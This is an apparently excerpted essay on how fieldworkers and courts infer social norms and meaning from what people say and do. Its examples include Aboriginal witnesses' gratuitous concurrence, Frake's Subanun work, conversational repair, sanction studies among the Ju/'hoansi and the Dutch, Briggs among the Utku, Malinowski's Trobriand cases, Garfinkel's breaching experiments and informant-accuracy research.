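López's reply alerted Briggs that something was wrong, but a questioner who hears "yes" gets no such warning. Around 1980, the sociologist Kenneth Liberman described what he called gratuitous concurrence among Aboriginal people in Central Australia, who valued public agreement and would often agree with what white Australians said without having understood it. The linguist Diana Eades has described the same habit among Aboriginal people whose first language is English. Eades (2016), in *Judicial understandings of Aboriginality and language use*, defines it as saying yes to a question regardless of whether the speaker agrees with or even understands the proposition. Written descriptions of the habit go back to the mid-1800s.

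Aboriginal witnesses sometimes say yes to a question without agreeing with it. According to an account quoted in the Australian Human Rights Commission's 2007 court submission, *On Common Difficulties Facing Aboriginal Witnesses*, the speaker is often showing goodwill, in the hope that "things will work out between us". Fear can produce the same answer. In *R v Anunga* (1976), the judge remarked that even Aboriginal people who were not especially courteous would tell a policeman what they thought he wanted to hear. Other people do this too, if less often. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, and people who rate language models' answers can reward agreeable ones.

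How strongly a yes supports a suggestion depends on how often the person also says yes to false ones. Suppose two witnesses both say yes to every true suggestion, but the first also says yes to 80 in every 100 false suggestions and the second to only 10. If a listener starts out thinking a suggestion is as likely to be true as false, a yes from the first witness should raise the probability that it is true from 50% to about 56%, and a yes from the second to about 91%. A court can't tell these apart from the transcripts, because the recorded answer is "yes" in both. A no from either witness would show that the suggestion was false.

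Lawyers make matters worse by relying on leading questions, which contain the answer the questioner wants ("You hit him, didn't you?"). Some speakers of Aboriginal English also answer negative questions the other way round from standard English, so that "yes" to "Didn't you see him?" means they did not. In *De Rose v State of South Australia* (2002), the judge complained that counsel kept asking questions like "Did you go out or did you stay at home?" and that witnesses kept answering *uwa*, "yes". He recommended asking "Did you go out?" first. That removes the ambiguity, but a witness who is merely being agreeable will say yes to that too, so "Where were you?" would be safer.

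Other habits of conversation can instead make an honest witness look evasive to a court. Many Aboriginal people treat a long silence as a sign that someone is thinking properly about the question. The Australian Human Rights Commission adds that direct questioning is generally considered rude in Aboriginal culture, and that "I don't know" may be a protest at the style of questioning, as "quién sabe" may have been in Córdova. A witness who is asked how many drinks he had may answer that he must have had more than Freddie. If counsel insists on a number, the witness may give one to be helpful and a different one later, even if he remembers the evening well.

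### What happened in court

In *R v Kina* (1993), a Queensland appeal court overturned an Aboriginal woman's murder conviction because her lawyers had never found out her story, so the jury convicted her without hearing her defence. None of the lawyers had been trained to communicate with Aboriginal clients. The court, which had heard sociolinguistic evidence, blamed a mixture of "cultural, psychological and personal factors", so the case shows a broader failure of legal interviewing than gratuitous concurrence alone.

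The defendant in *R v Aubrey* (1995) was a 16-year-old from Cherbourg, Queensland's largest Aboriginal community, who had punched a man outside a hotel. The man died. The boy confessed in a police interview without a lawyer, although police rules required one for anyone "under disability", a category that covered many Aboriginal suspects. Two of the three appeal judges let the conviction stand, doubting that the category covered him. One of them found that he had "no difficulty in speaking and understanding English", partly because he had given some long, descriptive answers. The third judge would have excluded the confession. Eades points out that someone can speak English with ordinary grammar and vocabulary and still use "yes" and silence in an Aboriginal way, which a transcript is unlikely to reveal.

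Courts and governments have introduced safeguards. The judge in *Anunga* laid down guidelines for police in the Northern Territory. Officers should have suspects explain the right to silence back to them, phrase by phrase, rather than accept a yes when asking whether they understand it. They should look for proof from other sources even after an apparently frank confession. For trials, the Australian Human Rights Commission proposed letting witnesses tell their story with few interruptions, accepting times such as "before the store opened", and appointing a facilitator who knows both the local English and the court's. Counsel would ask leading questions only if they had to put their client's version to the witness and had failed to get the witness to concede it any other way.

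Dean Mildren, a judge in the Northern Territory, disallowed leading questions for witnesses he thought too suggestible. He also gave juries a short explanation of how Aboriginal people may use English, and in 1995 he and Eades drafted a standard version for Queensland. They qualified its claims throughout with words like "many", "often" and "may", and included a reminder that it is the jurors' job to decide which evidence to accept.

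### From a group to one witness

Those qualifications matter because a witness may not share a habit that is common in their group. In 1992 Eades judged that very few speakers of Aboriginal English could switch fully between Aboriginal and mainstream ways of communicating. Her 2016 article lists political leaders, judges, teachers and film-makers who switch in this way in public life. She expects this ability in people who have done well over a long time in mainstream schools and jobs, and probably also among non-Aboriginal neighbours and friends.

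The question in *Stack v WA* (2004) was whether an 18-year-old prosecution witness from Perth was such a person. The trial judge assumed that he might not be, gave the jury Mildren's explanation and stopped the defence from asking leading questions. The jury convicted the accused, who appealed, and two of the three judges sided with him over the leading questions. They noted that the witness lived in a suburb, had done well at school, spoke no Aboriginal language and had flatly contradicted counsel at several points. Eades replies that none of this shows whom he grew up talking to, and that someone who speaks only English may still speak it in an Aboriginal way. His contradictions are better evidence, but they don't prove that he meant every yes, because even the first witness in the example above says no to 20 of every 100 false suggestions. Still, the appeal judges had a reason to be strict,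 because an accused person has an interest in testing a hostile witness, and the trial judge had taken away the usual way of doing so.

Ignoring gratuitous concurrence also causes problems. At the trial in *R v Hart* (2006), the prosecution planned to call 50 Aboriginal witnesses about the murder of a child in Bowraville, New South Wales. Eades had written a report recommending that the jury hear an explanation like Mildren's. Defence counsel broadly accepted her findings, which he called "communication eccentricities", but argued that such directions would bring in assumptions that might not fit these witnesses. The prosecutor did not object. The judge instead told jurors that some Aboriginal witnesses might have trouble understanding or expressing themselves, particularly if English was not their first language, although it was the first language of people in Bowraville. Jurors who hear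 nothing about gratuitous concurrence still assume that a witness means by "yes" what they would mean. A judge in *Bowles v WA* (2011) gave this as a reason for using the directions.

In *Wotton v State of Queensland (No 4)* (2015), Justice Mortimer of the Federal Court of Australia accepted Eades's general evidence about Aboriginal ways of answering questions, but refused to let her identify where it applied in the testimony of four witnesses. Eades had not been in court and could work only from the transcript. The judge also worried that asking an expert to explain away one side's weak testimony would compromise her independence, and that choosing four witnesses out of many was selective.

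Fieldworkers can come back another day and ask the opposite question, which a court often can't do. If an informant says yes to "Should the eldest eat first?" and a week later to "Can anyone start when they like?", neither answer is good evidence. The same check gives linguists some protection against courteous yeses in their judgment tasks. Because it tests each person individually, the fieldworker doesn't have to guess from someone's ancestry or address whether they are likely to agree out of courtesy.

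### Finding the questions insiders ask

The American anthropologist Charles Frake addressed the problem by changing where the questions come from. In the 1950s he worked among the Subanun, who farm in the hills of Mindanao in the southern Philippines. Frake's *The Ethnographic Study of Cognitive Systems* (1962) criticises the habit of pointing at things and asking what people call them, which assumes that everyone divides the world into the same things and only the labels differ. Frake thought that ethnographers who sort what they observe into their own categories will miss how the people they study sort it.

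He proposed that ethnographers listen for the questions insiders ask one another. Many such questions come up when, for example, a child pesters a parent or a healer examines a patient. Once ethnographers have heard a question a few times and know what counts as an answer, they can turn it into a frame, a question with a blank in it. An ethnographer who has heard people ask "What is this made from?" about beer can ask it about other things, and then ask what else each ingredient is used for. Each answer can fill the blank in the next question. Because people already ask these questions, informants don't first have to work out what the ethnographer wants to know.

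The visitor at the family dinners asks who eats first. Perhaps the family never asks that, and instead somebody always calls out, "Is everyone here?" If the grandmother was always the last to sit down, a rule about waiting for the whole family would also explain all fourteen dinners.

Frake's best-known example is *How to Ask for a Drink in Subanun* (1964). He starts from Goodenough's idea that an ethnography should contain what a stranger would need to know to behave acceptably. A stranger who learned enough grammar to say "Give me a drink" in Subanun might be praised for his fluency, but he probably wouldn't be given any beer. At gatherings, the Subanun take turns drinking beer from a large jar through bamboo straws. The person providing the beer invites someone to drink. Before drinking, that guest asks each of the others in turn for permission. The order in which he asks and the terms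 of address he uses show how he sees his standing with each of them.

The talk then moves to the beer and who is drinking how much. If the party goes well, the conversation turns to gossip, then to serious matters, including legal disputes, and may end in a contest of songs and verses. Someone who talks well at the jar can gain influence over the group's decisions. An interviewer who asked for the Subanun word for "drink" would have learned almost nothing about this, and one who asked how disputes are settled might never have thought to ask about beer.

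### When the frame supplies the order

Critics objected that tightly structured questions produce orderly answers whether or not anybody thinks that way. An ethnographer who asks "What kinds of X are there?" and then asks the same about each reply will end up with a branching diagram, because an obliging informant can always come up with another answer. The anthropologist Robbins Burling raised a related doubt in *Cognition and Componential Analysis: God's Truth or Hocus-Pocus?* (1964). Even a short list of terms can be sorted in a great many ways that all fit the data, so a good fit doesn't prove that the analyst has found the way insiders sort them.

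Frake later conceded much of this. In a 1977 discussion that Cole, Dore and colleagues published as *A Conversation on Cognitive Anthropology with Charles O. Frake* (2015), he says that formal studies of kinship look clean because they rest on interviews, in which each kind of relative gets one agreed term. When researchers ask individuals what they call their actual relatives, the answers vary a great deal. He also observes that in ordinary life, one person rarely talks to another only to extract information. He had never meant his question frames as a cookbook, and blames his early articles for giving that impression. In the field, he first picked up ideas from many sources, then used formal questions to check them.

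Frames used this way have an advantage over an anthropologist's general impressions, because another researcher can ask someone else the same question and get a different answer. This partly answers the objection, but a second researcher who uses the same frame may only reproduce the order it created. It therefore matters whether anyone has heard people ask the question when no ethnographer was involved.

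Even when a question is well chosen, people may answer with a justification instead of a cause. When Cole and colleagues asked about models of how people make decisions, Frake brought up researchers who had interviewed fish sellers in Kumasi, Ghana, to model how they chose which market to go to. Frake suspected that such models capture what sellers would consider a reasonable explanation for their choices. These explanations are still useful for studying norms, because people hold one another to standards for what counts as a reasonable explanation, but they shouldn't be read as a record of what sellers do.

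Frake illustrated the difference with two neighbouring villages in the Italian Alps, which John Cole and Eric Wolf had studied. People in the German-speaking village said that one son should inherit the whole farm. People in the other village, who spoke a Romance language and thought of themselves as Italian, said that all the children should get a share. Always following the first rule would have left some people landless, and always following the second would have left others with tiny plots. Either would have been ruinous, so each village broke its own rule about half the time. Frake admitted that he was exaggerating a little. In his telling, an observer who only looked at the land would have concluded that the villages had the same custom, while one who only interviewed people would have reported opposite customs. When a family divided its land, the Italians approved, while the Germans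 said that the circumstances had left them no choice.

By 1977 Frake preferred to collect such comments as events happened. He would watch what two people did and find out whether the onlookers took it as an insult, a joke or nothing unusual. He could ask them, "Is this what you'd expect in this situation?" He would not set out to observe a quarrel, because people who throw things at each other may be friends.

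## Watching corrections, sanctions and disputes

Frake asked onlookers what they made of an event, but people often react without being asked. When somebody does something wrong, others may correct or tease him, stop visiting him, or complain about him to a chief. These reactions can reveal norms that nobody would think to mention in an interview. They are also easy to misread, and the most common kind of correction usually isn't about anyone's conduct.

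### Repair in conversation

People constantly misspeak, mishear and misunderstand one another, and linguists call their efforts to fix these problems "repair". Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), studied a large collection of recorded conversations and found that speakers correct themselves far more often than others correct them. Speakers get the first chance, because they can break off in the middle of a sentence or add a correction at the end. Listeners usually wait until the speaker has finished, and often a moment longer, which gives the speaker another chance. When listeners do step in, most only point to the problem and leave the speaker to fix it.

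In one recorded game of water tag, a boy named Steven counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". The other children let him finish. Then Susan repeats the last few numbers as a question, and Steven says them again, still with the eleven. Nancy asks, "Eleven?", and he changes it to seven, though neither girl has told him the right number. Susan tells him that's better.

An outsider who listens for corrections will therefore miss many mistakes. In another recording, a cosmetics saleswoman describes a scent as "the newest fragrances", and her customer just says "Uh huh." Schegloff and colleagues explain that a listener who understands a remark well enough to correct it can also reply to it, and people normally reply. So a fieldworker who says something ungrammatical and gets a sensible answer has learned only that the listener understood it. When listeners do correct someone, they often phrase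 the correction as a question ("You mean narrow?") or turn it into a joke.

Children may be an exception. Schegloff and colleagues had the impression, from passing observation and a limited number of recordings, that parents correct children more openly, and they suggested that this may apply to anyone still learning. The visitor at the family dinners should therefore listen to what the adults tell the youngest cousin. The adults may also correct the visitor if they see him as a learner, or let his mistakes pass because he is a guest.

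Other researchers checked whether repair works the same way in other languages. Moerman (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in a Tai Conversational Corpus*, found the same organisation in three dialects of Tai. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, compared 12 languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Argentine Sign Language and Siwu, a language of Ghana. They filmed relaxed conversations among relatives and friends. In 48.5 hours of talk, listeners signalled a problem 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes.

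In all 12 languages, listeners used the same three kinds of signal. "Huh?" doesn't specify the trouble, "Who?" asks about one part of the remark, and "She had a boy?" offers a guess for the speaker to confirm. People chose the most specific signal they could, though noise or distraction made "Huh?" more likely. A newcomer can therefore expect to recognise repair early on, even in a language they barely speak. Repair may be less complete in written discussion. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* reports that users often start repairs that nobody completes, which leaves a reader unsure what the trouble was.

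### Telling a repair from a rebuke

The same words can repair a misunderstanding or penalise a breach. Suppose the grandson asks for the rice with his mouth full and his grandmother says, "What?" If she didn't hear him, he can just repeat himself more loudly. If she is reproaching him, that will make things worse, and he has to swallow and ask again properly. The visitor should therefore write down both what she said and which reply she accepted.

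The two can also overlap. Schegloff and colleagues observe that people regularly hear a listener's request for repair as a sign that the listener is about to disagree. Someone who replies "You're doing what?" to a cousin's wedding plans has probably heard them. If the cousin defends the plans instead of repeating them, she has taken the question as an objection, and her answer is evidence of what she thinks needs defending.

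### When an expected response is missing

Silence can also be evidence of a norm, but only when a particular response has just become due, such as an answer after a question or a greeting after a greeting. A visitor learns nothing when nobody sings or shakes hands at a family dinner, because neither was due. In one of the recordings that Schegloff and colleagues use, Roger asks what the others think. Two seconds pass, Ken says "Hm?", and Roger says, "Forget it," which shows that he had been expecting an answer.

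Researchers can watch how people react when someone leaves out an expected act. If a girl walks past her uncle without greeting him, he may greet her again, ask whether she is ill, or complain about her later. Her mother may tell him that the girl can't have heard him. An excuse like this is good evidence of a norm, because people don't usually make excuses for omissions that nobody minds.

Communities differ in how long a pause has to last before an answer counts as missing, as the long silences of Aboriginal witnesses showed. Outsiders therefore have to learn both which responses are expected and how soon.

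### Counting what people do about breaches

Two studies provide counts of sanctions in daily life. Wiessner (2005), in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, analysed 308 conversations among a people of the Kalahari, in Botswana and Namibia. In 1974 the Ju/'hoansi still got nearly all their food by hunting and gathering. In that year and again in 1996–97, Wiessner set aside blocks of three or four hours and took notes on every conversation among more than three people, however trivial. She then followed what happened over the next days, weeks or months.

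Of the 308 conversations, 171 contained criticism of somebody and only 22 contained praise. People praised generosity just once. Wiessner explains that among the Ju/'hoansi, even a "thank you" would imply that sharing was more than routine. An English visitor who didn't know this might think them rude for not saying it.

Wiessner's four kinds of criticism often came in sequence. When a man acted like a big shot, people first mocked him. If he carried on, they criticised him harshly over the following days, and in one case they stopped sharing meat with him until he left for a few weeks. An outsider who saw only the first evening would have seen people teasing a friend, and an outsider who was the target might mistake a routine insult for a serious reproach.

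The amount of criticism is a poor guide to how much a norm matters. Ju/'hoansi seldom criticised people who were regularly lazy, and Wiessner recorded only five complaints about low effort. But others thought less of lazy people, who had fewer chances to marry or find exchange partners. Complaints about neglected relatives declined in the 1990s, when the government started to deliver food and pensions, while complaints about drunkenness rose as alcohol became easier to get. The norms themselves may not have changed in either case. If a norm is so strong that nobody breaks it, an observer may never hear a complaint about it.

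The Ju/'hoansi themselves considered some of the criticism unjustified. They attributed 6% of it to pure jealousy, and others told those complainers to be quiet. A fieldworker who recorded only the accusation would have inferred a norm that the rest of the camp rejected. Bystanders who kept silent did not necessarily disagree with a complaint. Everyone present joined in on only 43 of the 128 occasions when a group criticised someone. Some held back out of loyalty to a relative, even when they thought the criticism was fair, and this left the offender with enough friends to stay in the camp.

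In 39% of cases, offenders heard the complaint and made no visible response, but Wiessner estimates that a third of those complaints later changed the offender's behaviour. A respected cattle owner, accused of failing to share meat, listened to extensive criticism in silence. Some time later he remarked that one of his cows was behaving dangerously, slaughtered it and shared out the meat. An observer who didn't know about the earlier complaints would have thought he killed the cow only because it was dangerous.

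For *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) sent 257 people in the Netherlands a survey on their phones at seven every evening for two weeks. Participants reported whether anyone had done something that day that they considered immoral, unacceptable or improper, either to them or to somebody else, and how they had responded. They completed 2,888 surveys and reported at least one such act in 1,236 of them. Each survey allowed one act against the participant and one against someone else, so the total came to 1,468 acts.

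| Study | Response | Share of cases | What a newcomer might make of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiessner | Mocking, joking or mime | 22% | People enjoying themselves |
| Wiessner | Open complaint or mild criticism | 41% | Grumbling |
| Wiessner | Harsh criticism | 35% | A quarrel |
| Wiessner | Criticism with violence | 2% | A fight |
| Molho and colleagues | Telling someone else when the offender was absent | 44% | Ordinary talk, if the newcomer hears it at all |
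| Molho and colleagues | Confronting the offender | 35% | A quarrel or a rebuke |
| Molho and colleagues | Avoiding the offender | 35% | Probably nothing |

The Dutch percentages overlap because a person could respond to the same act in all three ways. They also depend on each participant's own opinion of what was improper. A participant might disapprove of something that most of the neighbours would allow, so the study doesn't establish that a shared norm lay behind each reaction. The daily survey may also have made participants notice more bad behaviour and step in more often than usual.

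### How much an outsider would see

Dutch participants who were there when the breach happened confronted the offender more often than those who weren't, but still only in 43% of cases. If the Dutch figures are typical, a lodger who was present at every breach would see somebody confront the offender less than half the time. The rest of the enforcement would consist of conversations that people might not let him hear, or of people not inviting the offender to things.

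The confrontations that do occur are also an uneven sample. Molho and colleagues found that people were more likely to confront someone who had wronged them personally, someone they valued, and someone over whom they had power. When an act seemed more wrong, people gossiped about the offender and avoided him more, but confronted him slightly less. A lodger who ranked the norms of a Dutch household by how often people confronted violators might therefore conclude that leaving dishes in the sink was more serious than betraying a friend.

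Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi looks much more open. In 69% of cases, the offender was present or within earshot, and an evening complaint could reach every hearth in the camp. Part of the difference comes from the methods. Wiessner studied group conversations, which she points out cannot reveal people who quietly withhold help to show displeasure, whereas Molho and colleagues asked about avoidance directly. But communities probably differ too, because people also have norms about which sanctions are proper. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* found that people in higher-income countries tended to consider gossip more appropriate.

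Suppose that people openly object to 40% of breaches when a norm exists, and to the same act 5% of the time when there is no norm, perhaps because they are in a bad mood. A visitor who starts out thinking that a norm is as likely as not should raise its probability to 89% after one objection, but lower it only to 39% after one act that nobody objects to. After five such acts, the probability is still 9%, if the five silences are independent. If the family said nothing all five times because they favour the nephew who did it, the visitor has learned little more than from one silence. Norm-inference algorithms that learn from sanctions need similar assumptions about how often people let a breach pass.

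Outsiders should not treat every interruption as a possible sanction. At the rate Dingemanse and colleagues measured, listeners signal trouble hearing or understanding more than 40 times in an hour of conversation, whereas the Dutch participants reported about one breach of a norm every two days.

### Jean Briggs among the Utku

The anthropologist Jean Briggs (not the Charles Briggs who interviewed the Lópezes) was sanctioned without noticing it. In the early 1960s she went to live with the Utku, a small Inuit group in the Canadian Arctic, in a fishing camp 150 miles from the nearest settlement. A man named Inuttiaq and his family took her in as an adopted daughter. In *Emotions Have Many Faces* (Briggs 2000), she lists her failings as a daughter. She could be slow to make tea when her family asked for it, she worried about sharing her supplies, and she sulked and snapped at people.

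After about a year, some American sport fishermen asked to borrow the camp's last usable canoe. Inuttiaq had told her privately to say that he didn't want to lend it, so she did. But he had only been wishing aloud, and would never have refused the men himself, because refusing was discourteous and he feared what they might do in return. The fishermen flew out the next day to escape the ice, but the Utku assumed they had left in anger.

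The camp then began to shun her, but she didn't realise it. In a passage from *Never in Anger* (1970) that Lafleur (2011) reproduces, she describes feeling tired and depressed and thinking that she needed a holiday. Few people came to her tent, and those who did smiled. Most of the able-bodied adults had left to hunt caribou, and she was busy typing and glad of the quiet.

Then Pala, Inuttiaq's father-in-law, gave her a letter to keep for the next plane, and she read it to practise her Inuktitut. He had written it ten days earlier, on the day the fishermen left. In it he called her a liar who got angry easily, and added that "we wish more and more that she would leave." Thinking back over those ten days, she could not recall any change in how warmly the Utku had treated her. In her later account, she mentions letters from two members of the camp and leaves open whether they meant her to read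 them.

Briggs's evidence before the letter was weak because people avoid someone by doing less of what they usually do, so an outsider has to know how often they would otherwise have visited. She knew the camp well by then, but the hunting trip and her typing had changed what was usual, and either could innocently explain an empty tent. Once she had read the letter, she could see small withdrawals everywhere, though she sometimes still persuaded herself that she was imagining them. Without the letter, she would have found it hard to prove either interpretation.

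She also learned from the letter what she had done wrong, which she could not have learned from the shunning alone. She might otherwise have thought she was shunned over the canoe, but Pala complained mostly about her temper. She went on to study Inuit ideas about emotion and found that the Utku considered happy people safe and anger both childish and dangerous, because an angry person might kill.

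One correction took four years to reach Jean Briggs. While the camp was shunning her, and before she realized it, she asked Pala directly whether she could go fishing with him, which forced him to refuse to her face. Nobody reproached her for it at the time. In 1968, she asked Inuttiaq what the word *katsungngaittuq* meant, and he answered that it was how she had been when Pala didn't want to take her fishing. Later he pointed to his two-year-old daughter, who was whining for oats in her tea, as another example.

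### Learning from disputes

The Utku kept their disapproval almost invisible, but open disputes are easier to observe. When people quarrel, they say which norms they think the other side has broken, and the outcome shows which of those norms the community will enforce. The law professor Karl Llewellyn and the anthropologist E. Adamson Hoebel based a method on this in *The Cheyenne Way* (1941). They adapted the technique of American case lawyers to study the Cheyenne, and called the disputes they collected trouble cases. *E. Adamson Hoebel and the Anthropology of Law* (1973) credits the book with opening a new era in anthropologists' study of law.

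A fieldworker who uses the method asks about particular disputes instead of general rules. For each dispute, they find out who did what, who complained, what each side argued, how it ended and whether people accepted the result. Comparing cases helps to separate the rules people enforce from those they only recite.

*Crime and Custom in Savage Society* (1926), based on Bronislaw Malinowski's fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands off New Guinea, describes a dispute that shows how much such cases can reveal. Trobrianders trace kinship through mothers, so a chief's heirs are his sister's sons. But To'uluwa, chief of the village of Omarakana, favoured his own son, Namwana Guya'u, who lived there and quarrelled with the chief's nephews. Eventually the son took one nephew, Mitakata, before the colonial official, who sent Mitakata to prison for about a month.

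That evening, while the families ate supper, Mitakata's eldest brother stood in front of his hut and shouted across the silent village. He told Namwana Guya'u that the brothers' family had allowed him to live there, eat their food and build on their soil, and that he was a stranger and must go. A sister and another nephew repeated the message. Namwana Guya'u left before the night was over and settled in his mother's village. His father grieved in his hut for three days but could do nothing, because his kinsmen had acted within their rights.

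A visitor to Omarakana before the quarrel would have seen the chief's son living comfortably in his father's village, and might well have recorded a norm that sons live with their fathers. Only the quarrel made it clear that he lived there by his hosts' permission, which they could withdraw even when the chief wanted him to stay.

Critics object that disputes are not a fair sample of social life, and the Trobriand evidence supports them. Malinowski says that powerful men commonly favoured their sons, which often caused no trouble if the son and the nephew were both tactful. Kayla'i, another chief's son, stayed on in his dead father's village and was on excellent terms with the successor. A collection of trouble cases would include Namwana Guya'u but leave out Kayla'i, breaches that people settled quietly, and norms that everyone follows.

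The legal training behind the method may add to the problem. *Limitations of the Case-Method in the Study of Tribal Law* praises Hoebel for insisting that anthropologists record trouble cases, and traces the form of his studies partly to Anglo-American case law. Lawyers often study hard cases, in which two rules conflict or it is unclear how a rule applies. Memory also affects which cases are recorded. The Cheyenne disputes span more than sixty years, and Hoebel did his fieldwork in the mid-1930s, so he must have heard many of them as stories. People who retell a dispute decades later are likely to choose a dramatic one and to make its moral clearer than it was at the time.

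The objection is strongest against using disputes to estimate how people usually behave, and it matters less for finding out whether a norm exists. In Omarakana, everyone acted as though the nephews had the right to expel the chief's son, including the chief, who badly wanted to deny it. Even a single case is strong evidence of a rule when the people it hurts accept it.

### A breach that everyone knew about

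Malinowski's account of a boy named Kima'i shows what a fieldworker can miss when no dispute has broken out. During his first months in the Trobriands, Malinowski heard wailing and learned that Kima'i, who was about sixteen, had fallen from a coconut palm and died. It was the first funeral he had seen there, and he was so absorbed in the ceremony that he paid little attention to two odd facts: another youth had a severe wound, and the boy's village and the village where he was buried seemed hostile to each other. He discovered only much later that Kima'i had killed himself.

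Kima'i had been having an affair with his mother's sister's daughter. They belonged to the same clan, and Trobrianders forbid sex between members of a clan. People knew and disapproved, but did nothing. Then the girl's rejected suitor accused Kima'i of incest in front of the whole community, in words that Trobrianders consider intolerable. The next morning, Kima'i made a farewell speech, hinting at who had driven him to suicide, and then jumped. In the fight that followed, someone wounded the suitor.

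Malinowski (1916), in *Suicide as an Act of Justice*, had described such a suicide as a way of doing justice to a relative who had given offence. The suitor was not a relative, but Kima'i's speech still accused him and gave the boy's clansmen a duty to take revenge, which helps explain the fight.

If Malinowski had relied on interviews, he would have recorded an absolute prohibition on sex within the clan. Trobrianders told him that it horrified them and that it caused sores, disease and even death. Yet most of his informants also boasted of having done it, and they knew spells that were supposed to prevent the illness. He concluded that the seriousness of the offence depended on how closely the pair were related. Incest with a sister was almost unthinkable and an affair with a first cousin was very serious, but one with a distant member of the clan was easy to forgive.

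A fieldworker who had relied on watching would have made the opposite mistake and concluded that the affair was acceptable, because everyone knew about Kima'i and nobody acted. The norm was against the affair itself, not just against causing a scandal, since the suitor's accusation could ruin Kima'i only because the people who heard it agreed that he had done something shameful. The norm had existed all along, but nobody had had a reason to enforce it. Once the suitor made his accusation, everyone knew that everyone else had heard it, so neighbours could no longer behave as if they knew nothing.

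Malinowski later heard about an older case that followed the same course. A girl named Bomawaku had a lover from her own clan, her official suitor found out and insulted her in public, and she killed herself. Malinowski reconstructed both cases from what other people told him, and the survivors had reasons to blame the suitor, but in both accounts people tolerated the affair until someone denounced it.

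### Breaking norms on purpose

Malinowski depended on events he could not have arranged, but the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel had his students create disruptions. Garfinkel (1967) complained in *Studies of the routine grounds of everyday activities* that sociologists start from familiar scenes but have almost no methods for finding out what makes them familiar. He proposed to disturb such scenes and see how people tried to restore order.

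In one of his exercises, students misused repair by asking friends and relatives to clarify remarks that were already clear. When a woman mentioned that she had had a flat tyre, the student asked what she meant. She looked stunned, then replied angrily that a flat tyre was a flat tyre and that it was a crazy question. Her anger suggests a norm that usually goes unnoticed in conversation. People expect one another to fill in what is obvious, and someone who asks for repair without needing it lets the speaker down.

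For another exercise, students spent between fifteen minutes and an hour at home behaving like polite lodgers. They used formal terms of address, avoided anything personal and spoke only when spoken to. Of 49 students, five refused and four tried but failed. The other students' families were bewildered. They asked whether the student was ill, had been working too hard or had quarrelled with a fiancée. When the student offered no explanation, some relatives angrily called the behaviour selfish or rude, while others withdrew. An obituary of Garfinkel describes the reactions as "explosive".

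These two kinds of reaction support different conclusions. A mother who asks whether her son is ill has noticed that he isn't behaving as usual, and she might ask the same if he stopped eating breakfast. When she calls him inconsiderate, she is holding him to a standard, though it is hard to tell which one, because the students changed how they spoke, what they talked about and what they asked permission for all at once. Garfinkel also had only the students' own reports, and no comparison with families whose children had behaved oddly in some harmless way.

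Breaching can also show that a supposed norm is weakly enforced. Garfinkel sent students into shops to bargain over goods with fixed prices. Some were too anxious to try. Many who did were surprised to find they could sometimes get a lower price, and planned to bargain again. The students had never tested the norm because they expected embarrassment, and all of them would have told an interviewer that bargaining in such shops was out of the question.

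The families had not agreed to take part in research, and few found the explanation amusing. One student's sister answered, "We're not rats, you know." Another student refused the exercise because her mother had a heart condition. Fieldworkers have more reason to be careful, since they depend on their hosts and may not know how serious a breach is until they have committed it, and the Trobriand suitor's few words led to a death. It is safer to describe a breach and ask what people would think of it, or to study breaches that outsiders commit by accident.

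The visitor at the family dinners could not have repeated the lodger experiment, because he already addresses the parents formally, asks before he opens the fridge and avoids personal questions. The family considers this good manners in a guest, but they would ask their own daughter what was wrong if she behaved that way.

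## Comparing informants with one another

A guest can't easily test a family's rules by breaking them, but he can ask each relative in private and compare their answers. Suppose eight relatives all say that nobody eats before the grandmother. They may agree because the family has that rule, but they may also be describing what they saw at the same dinners, or giving the version the family likes guests to hear. The first relative may have told the others what the guest would ask. Their agreement is stronger evidence of a norm when these other explanations are less likely. A fieldworker who relies on one exceptional informant can't compare answers at all.

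### Checking reports against records

In the 1970s the anthropologist H. Russell Bernard and the mathematician Peter Killworth began testing whether informants could accurately describe events they had taken part in. They chose groups whose conversations they could log or watch, including deaf people who used teletypes, amateur radio operators, office workers and a fraternity. Then they asked each member to say who they had talked to.

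In *Informant Accuracy in Social Network Data V*, Bernard, Killworth and Sailer studied fifty-seven users of an early messaging system that logged their private messages. The system occasionally prompted them to list everyone they had exchanged messages with during a certain period, such as the previous day or a week in the previous month. On average, users had been in contact with six people and named 2.5. They forgot about two-thirds of their contacts, and about 30% of the people they named had not been in touch. More than half the time, they were wrong about whom they had dealt with most. Their answers were somewhat better for recent periods, but they still made many mistakes about a session that had ended less than twenty minutes earlier.

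In *The Problem of Informant Accuracy* (1984), Bernard, Killworth and colleagues reviewed these experiments alongside other researchers' checks on what people say about their health, income, diet and children. They concluded that "about half of what informants report is probably incorrect in some way."

That figure averages very different tasks, so a fieldworker shouldn't apply it to every question. Of 205 British government employees who had taken no sick leave in four and a half months, 192 said so. Of 228 who had taken some, only 74 gave the right answer. Community leaders in rural Mexico agreed on when their town had got electricity, and they were right. They agreed very little about what percentage of the townspeople usually ate eggs, which nobody can observe in public. Informants seem to be most reliable about public facts, and everyone at the table can see the order in which a family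 starts eating.

### Errors that follow the usual pattern

Many of informants' mistakes lean in one direction, and these can be evidence of norms, which random forgetting could not be. The review by Bernard and colleagues includes a comparison of Americans' accounts of the 1976 presidential election with official records. Of 736 people who had neither registered nor voted, 217 said they had voted. Of 1,417 who had done both, only 27 said they had not. A researcher measuring turnout should ignore the false claims, but they are good evidence that Americans thought a citizen ought to vote.

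Other mistakes reflect what is usual, regardless of what anyone approves of. David Kronenfeld and his co-workers asked people leaving restaurants what the waiters had been wearing. The restaurants had only waitresses, yet people agreed more closely about the waiters' clothes than about the waitresses'. They also described the music in more detail when no music had been playing. People who had noticed the waitresses remembered different details, while everyone could describe the imaginary waiters from the same general idea of a waiter.

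In this case, close agreement was a sign that nobody had seen anything. Bernard and colleagues call such general ideas "cultural norms", but most of them describe regularities rather than obligations. Diners don't think a restaurant has to play music, for example.

Kronenfeld also tried to distinguish memory from assumption. He and a colleague asked people about a talk they had attended in a room with a blue chalkboard, on a campus where all the other chalkboards were green. Most people said it was green. The researchers then repeatedly challenged everyone's answer. Those who had said blue kept to their answer, while most of those who had said green quickly abandoned theirs. A fieldworker could try this on two informants who disagree, but only where people don't change their answers out of courtesy to the questioner.

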